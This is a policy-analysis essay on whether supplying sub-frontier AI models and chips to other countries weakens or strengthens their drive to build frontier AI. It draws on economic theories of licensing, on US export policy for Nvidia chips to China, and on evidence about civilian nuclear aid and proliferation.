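# Does supplying sub-frontier AI dampen or stoke other nations' drive for frontier capability?

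## What is being supplied, and what would count as a stronger or weaker drive

A few companies, most of them American and the rest Chinese, make the most capable AI models. Nearly every other country gets its AI from them, often in a form somewhat short of the best: an older model, a limited version of a new one, or computer chips a grade below the top. People disagree about how this affects the recipients. Good-enough AI from abroad may leave them with little reason to build the most advanced systems themselves, but it may also push them to build such systems by training their engineers or frightening their ministers.

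A middle power here means a state with real industry and competent institutions but no leading AI developer of its own. Its ministries can rent last year's best American model over the internet. If its science minister asks for several hundred million dollars to train a national model, the work would take perhaps two years, and the result would probably be worse than the model the ministries already rent. The case for spending the money depends on whether the rented model will still be available in two years, and on how much the country loses in the meantime by not having this year's model.

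*Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka et al., 2026), describes the same choice between joining a very expensive race to train the most advanced models and concentrating on using other people's models. It advises most countries against joining the race. Whether governments that can get decent AI from abroad do stay out of the race is a separate, empirical question.

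### How far behind the supplied models are

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that exists at a given date. A sub-frontier model is either a capable model that trails the frontier by months or more, or a deliberately limited version of a frontier model. Both definitions depend on the date, so a frontier model can become sub-frontier without changing.

Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. In early December 2026, the gap between them and publicly available proprietary models was about three months on one measure. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached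 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the distance to the true frontier could be longer.

The lag is longer on tests that developers cannot see in advance. In the spring of 2026, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but the model looked only two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, found a similar pattern in October when it rebuilt its index so that 60 per cent of the weight fell on private tests or withheld answers. The gap between the leading American model and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12 (58 against 46). Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights, and the best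 models available to download scored 32. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private testers may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and that poor hosting would make the models look worse than they are.

The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in general capability in the first part of 2026, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cyber skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. Three to eight months seems a fair summary for the best open-weight models, with the higher figures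 more likely for the abilities that security ministries care about.

National champions are further back. France's Mistral released a preview of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 and describes it as competitive with the strongest open models. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that it scored 38 on the older Artificial Analysis index, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China but lower than open models from four Chinese developers. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page lists that Chinese model at 55 on the same index. Large 4's score fell to 25 on the rebuilt index, according to *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) from Le Fil IA, an automated French news digest. A French ministry that wants a model on its own machines can therefore download a considerably stronger one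 from China.

### Four forms of supply

Supplied AI reaches a country in several ways, and they leave very different things behind if the supplier changes its mind.

**Access over the internet.** The recipient sends requests and gets answers back, while the model and the chips stay with the supplier. Starting is cheap. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured costs of $0.96 to $13.04 per test task among the leading models. If the supplier closes the account, the recipient keeps the software it has built around the model, the habits of its staff, and the answers, which can be used for distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), but it has nothing that would run on its own. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) quotes a warning from Australia's national science agency that a country might need its own models if foreign ones became "too costly, inaccessible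 or abruptly changed in some way".

With **open weights**, the recipient holds a copy that it can adapt and nobody can recall. Taiwan built its TAIDE models by training Meta's open Llama models further on Taiwanese material, on a budget of $7.4 million. But weights don't include the instructions for making the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that a strict definition of open source requires. The recipient also needs hardware to run the model and has no right to the next version.

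**Second-tier chips** are AI chips that a supplier exports while keeping better ones back. The best-known example is Nvidia's H20, a processor cut down to meet American export rules for China. A government can use the same chips to run a foreign model for its hospitals or to train a model of its own. The supplier can refuse further shipments, but it usually has no control over chips that are already installed. Chips therefore help a rival programme more directly than any other form of supply.

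**Foreign-run data centres on the recipient's soil** give the recipient local jobs, legal jurisdiction over the building and, in an extreme case, the option of seizing it. The operator keeps the expertise and usually the right to set conditions. Song and colleagues cite the United Arab Emirates, which gained access to frontier American computing power by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. They are sceptical of firms that sell "sovereignty as a service", because hosting a data centre can look like control even as the country becomes more dependent. China's exporters offer something comparable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Chinese developer Zhipu markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" that lets countries such as Malaysia and Kenya host AI at home while still relying on Chinese technology.

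Actual deals often mix these forms. A country that rents an American model for its civil service may well run a Chinese open-weight model in its universities.

### A yardstick for "drive"

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control some or all of the models, computing power and data it relies on. Much of it has nothing to do with the frontier. Most of the government-backed models that Chavez surveyed in 2024 were meant to protect a national language or culture, and CSET argues that countries in practice settle for "partial sovereignty", controlling some layers of the technology and renting the rest. A government can spend heavily on sovereign AI without wanting to compete with OpenAI, so a rise in such spending is weak evidence of a drive for frontier capability, which here means an effort to have a frontier model of one's own.

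Four kinds of evidence bear on that drive, in rising order of cost and so of credibility:

1. **Official statements.** Singapore launched its SEA-LION models in 2023, citing a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities in LLMs". Statements are cheap, and this one does not mention the frontier. They count for most when a government names frontier capability as the goal.
2. **Money committed.** SEA-LION had about $52 million, the Dutch GPT-NL about $15 million. Canada had announced around $1.5 billion for computing by late 2024, though it had not yet decided what to buy. Announced money and spent money are different things, and so are money for training models and money for using them.
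3. **Computing power acquired.** France added 1,456 of Nvidia's H100 chips to its Jean Zay supercomputer, Denmark's Gefion has 1,528, and India set out to obtain 10,000 AI chips.
4. **A training run at frontier scale.** A run counts if it uses at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest known run at that date. The one-tenth line is a judgement call, but some line is necessary.

A country can acquire substantial computing power and still be far from completing a frontier-scale training run. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶, though it labels both figures speculative. Both models date from the summer of 2025. An H100 performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. On those assumptions, Gefion would need nearly three and a half years to train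 GPT-5 and about 26 years to train Grok 4, if it did nothing else. The original SEA-LION was further still from frontier scale. Its largest version had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 980 billion tokens (fragments of text), which implies about 4 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of thumb of six per parameter per token. GPT-4, released the same year, took some five hundred times as many.

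However, scale can be misleading, so it makes sense to consider how good a model is as well as how much computing power went into it. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/86 of Grok 4's total, but Epoch AI scores the two models about equally. Moonshot reached that level half a year after Grok 4, when it could use better methods and learn from stronger models. Gefion could complete a run of that size in under four months. Kimi K2.5 does not count as a frontier-scale run by the one-tenth rule, even though Moonshot is clearly ambitious.

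A more serious problem is that the yardstick reflects a government's means as well as its motives. The United States holds about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent, and Song and colleagues count only 32 countries that host AI-specific data centres. A government that badly wants a frontier model but cannot buy the chips will look much like one that never wanted a model. Conversely, some governments buy thousands of chips only to run foreign models for their own citizens, and so look more driven than they are. Statements and budgets help to tell these cases apart, but when they conflict, the strength of the drive is uncertain.

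### Compared with what?

Whether supply raises or lowers drive depends on what would have happened otherwise, so even a perfect measure of drive would not be enough to tell. Three alternatives are worth distinguishing.

The first alternative to supplying sub-frontier AI is denial, where the supplier sells nothing. The second is full frontier access, where the recipient gets the best model on the day it comes out. The third is supply followed by a cut-off, where the supplier withdraws access that the recipient has begun to rely on, as the United States did in June 2026.

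Suppose the science minister's country rents last year's American model and its cabinet approves a modest national programme. The cabinet would have approved a large programme if the Americans had refused to sell anything, and none if they had offered their newest model on secure terms. Sub-frontier supply has then weakened the country's drive compared with denial and strengthened it compared with full access, so two analysts using different baselines could report opposite findings and both be right. If the Americans cut off access a year later and the cabinet triples the budget, it becomes unclear whether to blame the original supply or its withdrawal. The withdrawal could not have happened without the supply, but the country might have had no reason to build if the supply had been reliable.

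A before-and-after comparison does not solve this problem. Governments almost everywhere have put more money into AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a budget that grows after a supply deal might have grown anyway. Suppliers also choose their customers and may prefer countries that had no frontier ambitions to begin with.

### Why nuclear history, and where it misleads

States have been supplying AI to one another for only a few years, which is little time to see a national programme start, let alone finish. Civilian nuclear power has a much longer record. Since Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, the nuclear powers have sold reactors and fuel and trained foreign engineers, but have mostly withheld the enrichment and reprocessing plants that can produce material for a bomb. The technology is dual-use and supplied in tiers, and researchers have had decades to see which recipients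 went on to seek weapons. They can also study states that acquired the means to build a bomb but stopped there (nuclear latency), including those that did so deliberately to keep the option open (hedging).

The parallel with nuclear technology is weak in two main ways. First, a state has either tested a bomb or it hasn't, and a bomb built to a decades-old design still deters. The AI frontier keeps moving, so a country that matches today's best model in 2028 will have built a sub-frontier one. Second, a state that wants a deterrent can't use a power reactor in place of a bomb, whereas last year's AI model is only slightly worse than this year's and will do much of the same work. Supplied AI should therefore be a better substitute for frontier AI than reactors were for bombs, at least until the gap in capability starts to matter.

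The other difference is that firms make and sell most AI. Washington can license or block chip exports, but it was Amazon that published Ergo's weights. Companies matter on the receiving side too. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed models. The French government has supported Mistral's fundraising and given it political backing, so the company's efforts are partly the state's. But a larger model from such a firm is evidence of national drive only to the extent that the government paid for the training run, provided the machines or promised to buy the result.

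## The case that supply dampens the drive

A government that already rents a good AI model has less to gain from building a better one than a government with no AI. This is the main argument that supply dampens the drive for frontier capability. American officials have used it to defend chip sales to China, and some policy analysts use a version of it to persuade middle powers to import American models. Economists worked out the underlying logic decades ago for firms and patents.

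### Why owning a good product makes a better one worth less

The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that an invention earns a greater reward in a competitive industry than under a monopoly, because a monopolist that invents something better gives up the profit it was already making. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

Suppose buyers want 100 units of a product, minus one for every dollar of its price, and each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $80, selling 20 units and making a profit of $400. In a competitive industry, the price falls to $60 and nobody makes a profit.

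Now someone finds a way to make the product for $10. The most profitable price is $55, which brings in 45 sales at $45 profit each, or $2,025. An outside inventor can collect all of it in royalties from the competitive firms, because $55 undercuts the old method. The monopolist would also make $2,025, but it was already making $400, so the invention is worth only $1,625 to it. If the research costs $1,800, only the outsider will do it.

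The ranking is the same for smaller improvements. If the new method costs $40 a unit, the outsider can charge a royalty of at most $20, since firms can always go back to the old method. The outsider then earns $800 on 40 sales, while the monopolist's profit rises by $500, from $400 to $900.

Arrow assumed that unit costs are constant, that the inventor can collect all its royalties, and that only the monopolist can invent in its market. The last assumption matters a great deal. In his textbook on industrial organisation, Tirole considers a market where a newcomer might make the invention instead. Two competing firms usually earn less between them than one monopolist, so the monopolist has more to lose from the newcomer's arrival than the newcomer has to gain. This "efficiency effect" gives the monopolist a reason to invent, and it can outweigh the replacement effect unless the invention is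 so large that the winner takes the whole market.

Arrow's result also concerns cheaper ways of making an existing product, whereas a frontier model is a better product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse for new products. In one of its models, a firm that sells the old product gains more from adding a better one than a newcomer would. But that reversal applies to a firm that sells both products, not to a country that rents last year's model rather than selling it.

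In the replacement effect as applied to states, the recipient is in the monopolist's position. What its ministries and companies gain from the foreign model, after paying the rent, corresponds to the monopolist's $400. Building a national frontier model would therefore add only the benefits of frontier AI minus that sum, while a country refused all supply would gain the full benefits. The efficiency effect also has a counterpart, since a state that expects an adversary to reach the frontier has a further reason to build. A rented model removes that reason only if it is also of some use against the adversary.

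### Licensing a rival out of research

Arrow's monopolist loses interest in research without anyone intending it, but Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, showed that an incumbent might deliberately make a rival lose interest too. According to the summary in Hasson (2004), *Horizontal Licensing*, an incumbent that faces a newcomer will license its technology before the newcomer starts its research. The incumbent gives up part of its market to avoid the risk of a rival with superior technology.

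Tirole gives a simplified version. Suppose a newcomer can spend $6 million on research to find its own way to make the incumbent's product, and each firm would then earn $10 million from sharing the market. Without a licence, the newcomer will do the research and make $4 million after paying for it, while the incumbent makes $10 million. If the incumbent offers a licence for $4 million, the newcomer makes $6 million, the incumbent makes $14 million, and nobody does the research. Any fee between zero and $6 million leaves both better off.

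In that example, the newcomer's technology would only have matched the incumbent's. The licence still discourages a newcomer that might find something better, because the replacement effect applies to the newcomer too. The licence has already lowered its costs, so a breakthrough would save it less.

The incumbent gains from this only if the newcomer would otherwise do the research. If the research cost $12 million, the newcomer would never have started, and a licence would deter nothing. Licensing can also backfire when the rival is too close. *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985) found that the option to license discourages research when two firms start with very different costs but encourages it when their costs are similar. So licensing works best on a rival that is far enough behind to welcome the licence but could catch up without it. It isn't obvious that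 any country fits that description in AI. China is close behind, and most middle powers may be too far behind to pose a threat.

Choi (1997), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing*, points out that Arrow's and Gallini's results both depend on a firm's current technology having no effect on its ability to invent the next one. If using the licensed technology teaches the rival how to improve on it, the licence may end up hurting the licensor. Firms have often dealt with this by licensing older technology. Choi cites a 1977 study of British companies with radically new products, which preferred to license earlier generations in India. In his model, the supplier can transfer either a "core" technology, which gives the buyer some chance of inventing the next technology first, or a "peripheral" one, which gives it none.

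This is the best theoretical argument for sub-frontier supply in particular. The recipient gets something useful enough to reduce its interest in research, but learns too little from it to threaten the supplier. However, Choi assumes that the buyer learns nothing that matters from the peripheral technology, which is doubtful for a chip or a set of model weights.

### The fourth-best chip

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. In July it changed its mind and promised to grant the licences. Explaining the decision on CNBC on 15 July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chip, but "the fourth one down". Quartz reported that he thought China was "more than capable" of making its own chips. He therefore wanted America to stay one step ahead of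 what the Chinese could build, so that they kept buying and their developers got "addicted to the American technology stack".

The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, made the same argument that day. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted American firms to take market share from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has an obvious commercial interest in the argument and was still making it when Congress questioned him in December 2026. *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, does not want the United States to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make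 them.

In Gallini's model, the incumbent licenses its technology to its rival. Nvidia would instead sell to Huawei's customers, so the pressure on Huawei would come from lost business. A Chinese AI company that buys H20s does not buy Huawei's Ascend chips, which leaves Huawei less revenue to spend on the next generation. The AI company's engineers also keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes as far easier to deploy and maintain than Huawei's equivalent. Huawei needs those engineers to use its own system and find the faults in it. Without a strong position at home, Huawei would also struggle to sell AI hardware in other countries. Washington would keep its controls on chipmaking machinery, much as the nuclear powers sold reactors but held back enrichment plants.

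Milton Mueller, an academic who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that export controls are creating the rival Washington fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers. But he also mentions the $47 billion chip fund that Beijing launched in May 2024. It was the third such fund, and the first dates from 2014, eight years before the broad American controls on AI chips. Beijing clearly wanted its own chip industry before anyone cut off the supply, although the controls may well have made it keener.

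Lutnick's argument was also about the drive to make chips, whereas this question is about the drive to build frontier models. The same sale could slow Huawei and help a Chinese laboratory train a better model. Nvidia designed the H20 with this worry in mind, cutting the raw computing power that matters most for training large models but giving the chip strong memory, which suits it to running finished ones. Even so, an adviser who cares mainly about frontier models could accept everything Lutnick said about Huawei and still oppose the sales.

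### A fixed ceiling or a moving one

Chips sold to keep customers away from Huawei have to be better than Huawei's, which are improving. Rhodium Group distinguishes two rules for dealing with this.

The Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" rule capped the performance of chips that could be sold to China, and the cap was then either held or tightened. As American chips improve, the gap between them and the best chip China can buy widens. The rule's weakness is that Huawei will eventually pass the cap, and from then on American firms will have nothing they are allowed to sell that a Chinese customer would want.

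Under a "sliding scale", the ceiling on exported chips rises as the recipient's own chips improve. Suppose the performance ceiling is 100 and Huawei's best chip scores 60. Nvidia sells chips rated at 100 and keeps most of the market. When Huawei reaches 110, it would take the market under a fixed ceiling, whereas a sliding one might rise to 120 and let Nvidia keep competing. The drawback is that China gets better imported chips each time the ceiling rises.

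Rhodium Group argues that the moving ceiling encourages the Chinese effort it is supposed to discourage. If Washington relaxes its limits whenever Huawei improves, Beijing's support for Huawei brings it better American chips as well as better Chinese ones. The obvious remedy is to relax the limits only slightly each time, so that Beijing gains little from the American chips.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed something close to this in a letter to Lutnick on 25 August 2025. He objected to "fourth best" because it ties the limit to American progress, so Nvidia's fourth-best chip would improve with every generation even if Huawei's chips did not. His proposal would instead allow only chips marginally better than the best China can make at commercial scale (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The Commerce Department would reset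 the limit using a yearly intelligence assessment and four measures: processing performance, performance density, the speed of connections between chips, and memory bandwidth. Chinese customers could rent chips in American-run data centres up to the same limit, though not for frontier training runs.

Moolenaar added a second limit, that China's total AI computing power, from domestic and imported chips combined, should not exceed 10 per cent of America's. He feared "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", since enough modest chips can do the work of better ones. The cap would rule out any sales for now, because China's total is already about a fifth of America's. The letter puts Huawei's output for 2025 at no more than 200,000 AI chips, against about 14 million that American companies were deploying, but China's total also includes chips it bought or made in earlier years.

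The two limits also work against each other, because Nvidia may sell better chips as Huawei's chips improve, but fewer as Huawei makes more of them. If Huawei's production grew quickly, American suppliers would have to leave the market just when Lutnick would most want them in it. The proposal makes good sense as a way to hold down China's computing power, but it would do less to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

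### Persuading allies to import

For allies, the argument starts from what they need. In *Import Imperatives*, published in early 2026, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that middle powers need AI close to the best available because they will compete with others who have it. Their companies will face better-equipped rivals, their officials will have to process large numbers of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and attackers will use stolen or near-frontier models.

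He doesn't think these countries can build such models themselves. They lack the capital, chips, energy and talent, as well as the revenue that funds American developers' next round. The most ambitious middle-power projects aim to match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. He proposes that governments import frontier AI under long-term national agreements, so that access doesn't depend on each company's subscription.

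Leicht worries about national champions because a government that has put a few hundred million into a national model can believe for years that the problem is in hand, while one that ignores AI will eventually get a shock and change course. A government with a national model may also force its own officials to use it. As an example of a forced home-grown product, Leicht says French civil servants spend the first five minutes of a meeting trying to log into a French video tool and then switch to a phone call.

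In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) propose that middle powers aim to adapt imported frontier AI to their economies and public services better than anyone else, instead of pursuing frontier capability themselves. Dean Ball had previously advised the Trump administration on AI. In their summary, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, they warn governments against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives".

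Leicht warns exporters that he expects some middle powers to try building their own AI if they aren't offered terms they find tenable. This would cost those countries a great deal and lose the exporter sales. He agrees with Lutnick that supply can weaken the drive, but disagrees about how good the supply has to be. Lutnick thought the fourth-best chip would keep Chinese developers buying, whereas Leicht thinks importers want the best models and that second-rate access is one of the things that might lead them to build their own.

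Australia has come closest to following this advice. Its 2025 National AI Plan did not aim to build a frontier model at home. *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future*, published in The Strategist, supports that choice because such a model would cost billions and fall behind within months. After the June 2026 cut-off, the United States Studies Centre in Sydney still did not favour building one. It noted that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland had all invested in national AI without matching the leading American or Chinese models, and it wanted Australia to lobby for priority access instead.

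Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, gives the fullest version of the Australian case. She considers a proposal to spend up to A$5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories" and concludes that the money would buy a sub-frontier model at best. That model would be too weak to replace frontier models if the United States restricted access to them, and importing would be cheaper if access stayed open. She argues that Australia should accept its dependence and bargain over the terms, using assets such as gallium and land for data centres.

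Her argument is persuasive as advice, but it supports the dampening view less than it seems to. If Australia couldn't build a frontier model even after losing access, then access isn't what stops it from trying. Imports may well discourage the A$5 billion programme, but that programme would never have reached the frontier.

### What the view has to assume

Supplying sub-frontier AI weakens the drive only if that AI is good enough for the purposes that would otherwise justify a national programme. Last year's model can summarise hospital records well, but cyber defence is more demanding because the defender needs to find the flaws that an attacker's model can find. Merchant points out that Australian organisations were not in the first group to get Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual cyber skills, and she argues that no sub-frontier model would have been an adequate substitute.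 A government could be content with imported AI for nearly everything and still want a frontier model for its intelligence agency.

The recipient must also expect access to last as long as a national programme would take. Leicht lists three dangers of increasing severity: the supplier raises its prices, it runs short of computing power and serves other customers first, or it cuts the recipient off. When he wrote, he regarded the last as a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporter's credibility for a long time. On 12 June 2026 Washington ordered restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, and foreign users lost access that evening. Washington later lifted the controls, but by then commentary such as The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) had begun to treat foreign control over access as a reason to build. Reed (2026), who interviewed Leicht a week after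 the order, reports that he saw promise in middle powers developing frontier models together but thought it probably wouldn't happen.

Finally, the argument requires the recipient's government to respond to price and quality roughly as its companies do. Gallini's newcomer takes the licence because it makes more money with one. Chinese AI companies had similar reasons to prefer Nvidia, but Beijing can overrule them. Rhodium Group notes that Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred the H20 from new installations, whether or not anyone enforced them, and that regulators could also restrict foreign chips on security grounds. A government that sees dependence on America as a danger may pay extra for worse chips, even if Nvidia improves its offer. Lutnick's statement on television that the aim of the sales was addiction didn't help, and OODA Loop reported that some of China's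 senior leaders called his remarks "insulting".

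## The case that supply builds the capability it was meant to replace

Supply is said to dampen the drive for frontier capability because a country that already has a decent AI model gains less from a better one. But supply also lowers the cost of building a better one. A country that has worked with foreign reactors or chips for ten years has engineers who understand them, buildings and machines to use them in, and an agency that would like a bigger budget, so going further costs it less than starting from nothing. If the cost falls by more than the benefit does, a government that never wanted frontier capability may decide to build it.

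Nuclear specialists have worried about this since the 1940s. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disagrees with them but sets out their reasoning fairly. A civilian programme provides the means to make a bomb, because it trains physicists and its reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. It may also create a motive, since a nuclear establishment can lobby for weapons to gain money and prestige. And it offers political cover, because a government can say that it wants an enrichment plant only to make reactor fuel. Easier access to the means should lead more states to start weapons programmes and more of them to succeed. Lobbying should also lead more states to start, while cover helps only a state that has already decided to build a bomb. The number of states that start programmes is therefore better evidence of drive than the number that succeed.

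### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

The United States kept most of its nuclear technology to itself before Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. In *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, Hatz describes the programme that followed as a grand bargain in which countries got civilian technology in return for accepting oversight and limits on weapons work. The programme was also meant to strengthen American technological leadership and contain Soviet influence, so its rationale was an early form of the case for keeping China on American chips.

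India was an early customer. Homi Bhabha, a Cambridge-trained physicist close to the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had run its atomic energy commission since 1948. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States sold India the heavy water it needed. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in 1960. India had promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier insisted on inspections. Reactors of this type are particularly good at making plutonium for weapons.

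A country needs a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium from used fuel. India had built one at Trombay, near Bombay, by the mid-1960s, with design help from an American firm and a chemical process that the United States had declassified. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained at American nuclear facilities between 1955 and 1974.

None of this committed India to a bomb. Nehru opposed nuclear weapons in public, although Bhabha wanted to keep the option open. In October 1964, China tested its first bomb, two years after defeating India in a border war. Bhabha said India could do the same within 18 months. Nehru's successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, resisted at first but soon allowed work on a "peaceful" nuclear explosive. Bhabha died in a plane crash in 1966, and the next head of the commission, Vikram Sarabhai, thought a bomb was a poor use of money. Some physicists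 at Trombay carried on anyway. Indira Gandhi approved a test in 1972, and on 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS.

Nearly every part of the mechanism appears in this story. The supplied reactor made the plutonium, foreign training produced many of the people, and the laboratory kept the project going under a director who didn't want it. Supply is harder to blame for the wish for a bomb, since Bhabha wanted one early on and the Chinese test led politicians to want one too. But Shastri was deciding what to do with a reactor and a reprocessing plant that India already had. Without CIRUS, he would have been deciding whether to begin a programme that might take a decade or more.

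American officials continued to favour supply after the test. Miller quotes a government study dated 23 May 1974, five days later, which argued that a "vigorous" programme of commercial cooperation would help the United States maintain influence over foreign nuclear programmes.

South Africa is a less direct case. Its SAFARI-1 research reactor started up in March 1965. *Into the Cold War* reports that South Africa and the United States renewed their nuclear cooperation in 1967 for another ten years, despite apartheid. South Africa later built six bombs, but it used uranium enriched in its own plant. American help probably mattered mainly through the people it trained.

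### Do countries that get civilian help seek weapons more often?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether the Indian pattern was general, using data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann advised the United States and other big suppliers to reconsider whether to give it.

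A signed agreement is a loose measure of help, though. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Some of these, such as Denmark and New Zealand, never sought weapons, but Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria all did at some point. Cases like these can strengthen the link between agreements and the pursuit of weapons even if little technology arrived.

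*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, rather than from individual governments. Miller lists it among the studies that support the conventional view, for its finding that states are more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons if they receive IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from making reactor fuel to reprocessing it). This is useful evidence because an international agency has less reason than a great power to favour allies. But the agency's members request the projects they want, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to request help with the fuel cycle.

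### The selection problem

That last difficulty affects all of this research. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 privately want a bomb. Fifteen of those 20 sign civilian agreements, because the technology would be useful and the agreement gives them an excuse to have it. Twenty of the 80 countries that don't want a bomb also sign. Civilian help has no effect on weapons in this example. Forty per cent of the countries that want a bomb start a programme, whether or not they signed, and none of the others do.

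| | Signed an agreement | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Want a bomb | 15 countries, 6 start | 5 countries, 2 start |
| Don't want a bomb | 20 countries, 0 start | 60 countries, 0 start |
| All countries | 35 countries, 6 start (17%) | 65 countries, 2 start (3%) |

A researcher who doesn't know what governments privately want can use only the bottom row. There, countries that signed appear more than five times as likely to start a weapons programme, even though signing had no effect.

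Cautious suppliers would produce the opposite error. Suppose they turned away most of the countries they suspected, so that only 5 of the 20 signed, along with 40 of the other 80. Two of the 45 signatories (4 per cent) would then start programmes, compared with 6 of the 55 other countries (11 per cent), and help that had no effect would appear to prevent proliferation.

In a companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann used the same agreements to study why suppliers sign them. Strategic motives explained the agreements well, and concern about proliferation explained very little. This makes the first error more likely than the second, because a supplier trying to strengthen its friends will often help countries with dangerous neighbours, which have reasons of their own to want a bomb.

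Fuhrmann's result about security threats therefore has two possible readings. A threat may lead a country to turn its existing technical base into a weapons programme, as happened in India after 1964, or to seek both civilian help and a bomb. Fuhrmann's short histories of India and Pakistan supplement his statistics by showing the order of events. India's reactor agreement came eight years before the Chinese test. Pakistan launched its weapons programme while its first power reactor was under construction, eleven months before the reactor began operating. Help came first in both countries, but a country may also sign an early agreement because it already has weapons in mind, as Bhabha's case suggests.

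### Sensitive help

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as his article. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist then at Georgetown University, had already published results that pointed to a much narrower danger.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) counted only "sensitive" assistance: help with designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. He excluded training, fuel services and reactors. He found twelve countries that had received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000. His main outcome was whether a country acquired a bomb. Nine countries acquired one in that period, including three of the twelve recipients (China, Israel and Pakistan). North Korea, another recipient, tested a bomb in 2006.

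Kroenig's hazard model estimates the chance that a country without a bomb acquires one in a given year. Before adjusting for other differences between countries, the chance was about 28 times as high for recipients of sensitive help. After he adjusted for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government, it was about eight times as high, an increase of 711 per cent. Much of the raw gap therefore came from the kind of country that gets such help. The adjusted estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a plausible range from about 2 to 28 times.

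Kroenig dealt with selection in two further ways. First, he matched recipients with similar countries that had received no sensitive help. Before matching, 76 per cent of the recipients' yearly observations involved an enduring rivalry with another state, compared with 27 per cent for other countries. After matching, the figures were 77 and 74 per cent, and the estimated effect rose to nearly 13 times. But matching can only even out measured differences, which don't include a cabinet's private wish for a bomb.

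Kroenig also ran the comparison on only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, all of which presumably wanted a bomb. Sensitive help still made success more than four times as likely in a given year. This comparison protects better against the selection problem, but it shows only that help makes determined states more likely to succeed, whereas the worry about supply is that it makes states determined in the first place. Kroenig does mention similar results when he changed the outcome from acquiring weapons to exploring or pursuing them.

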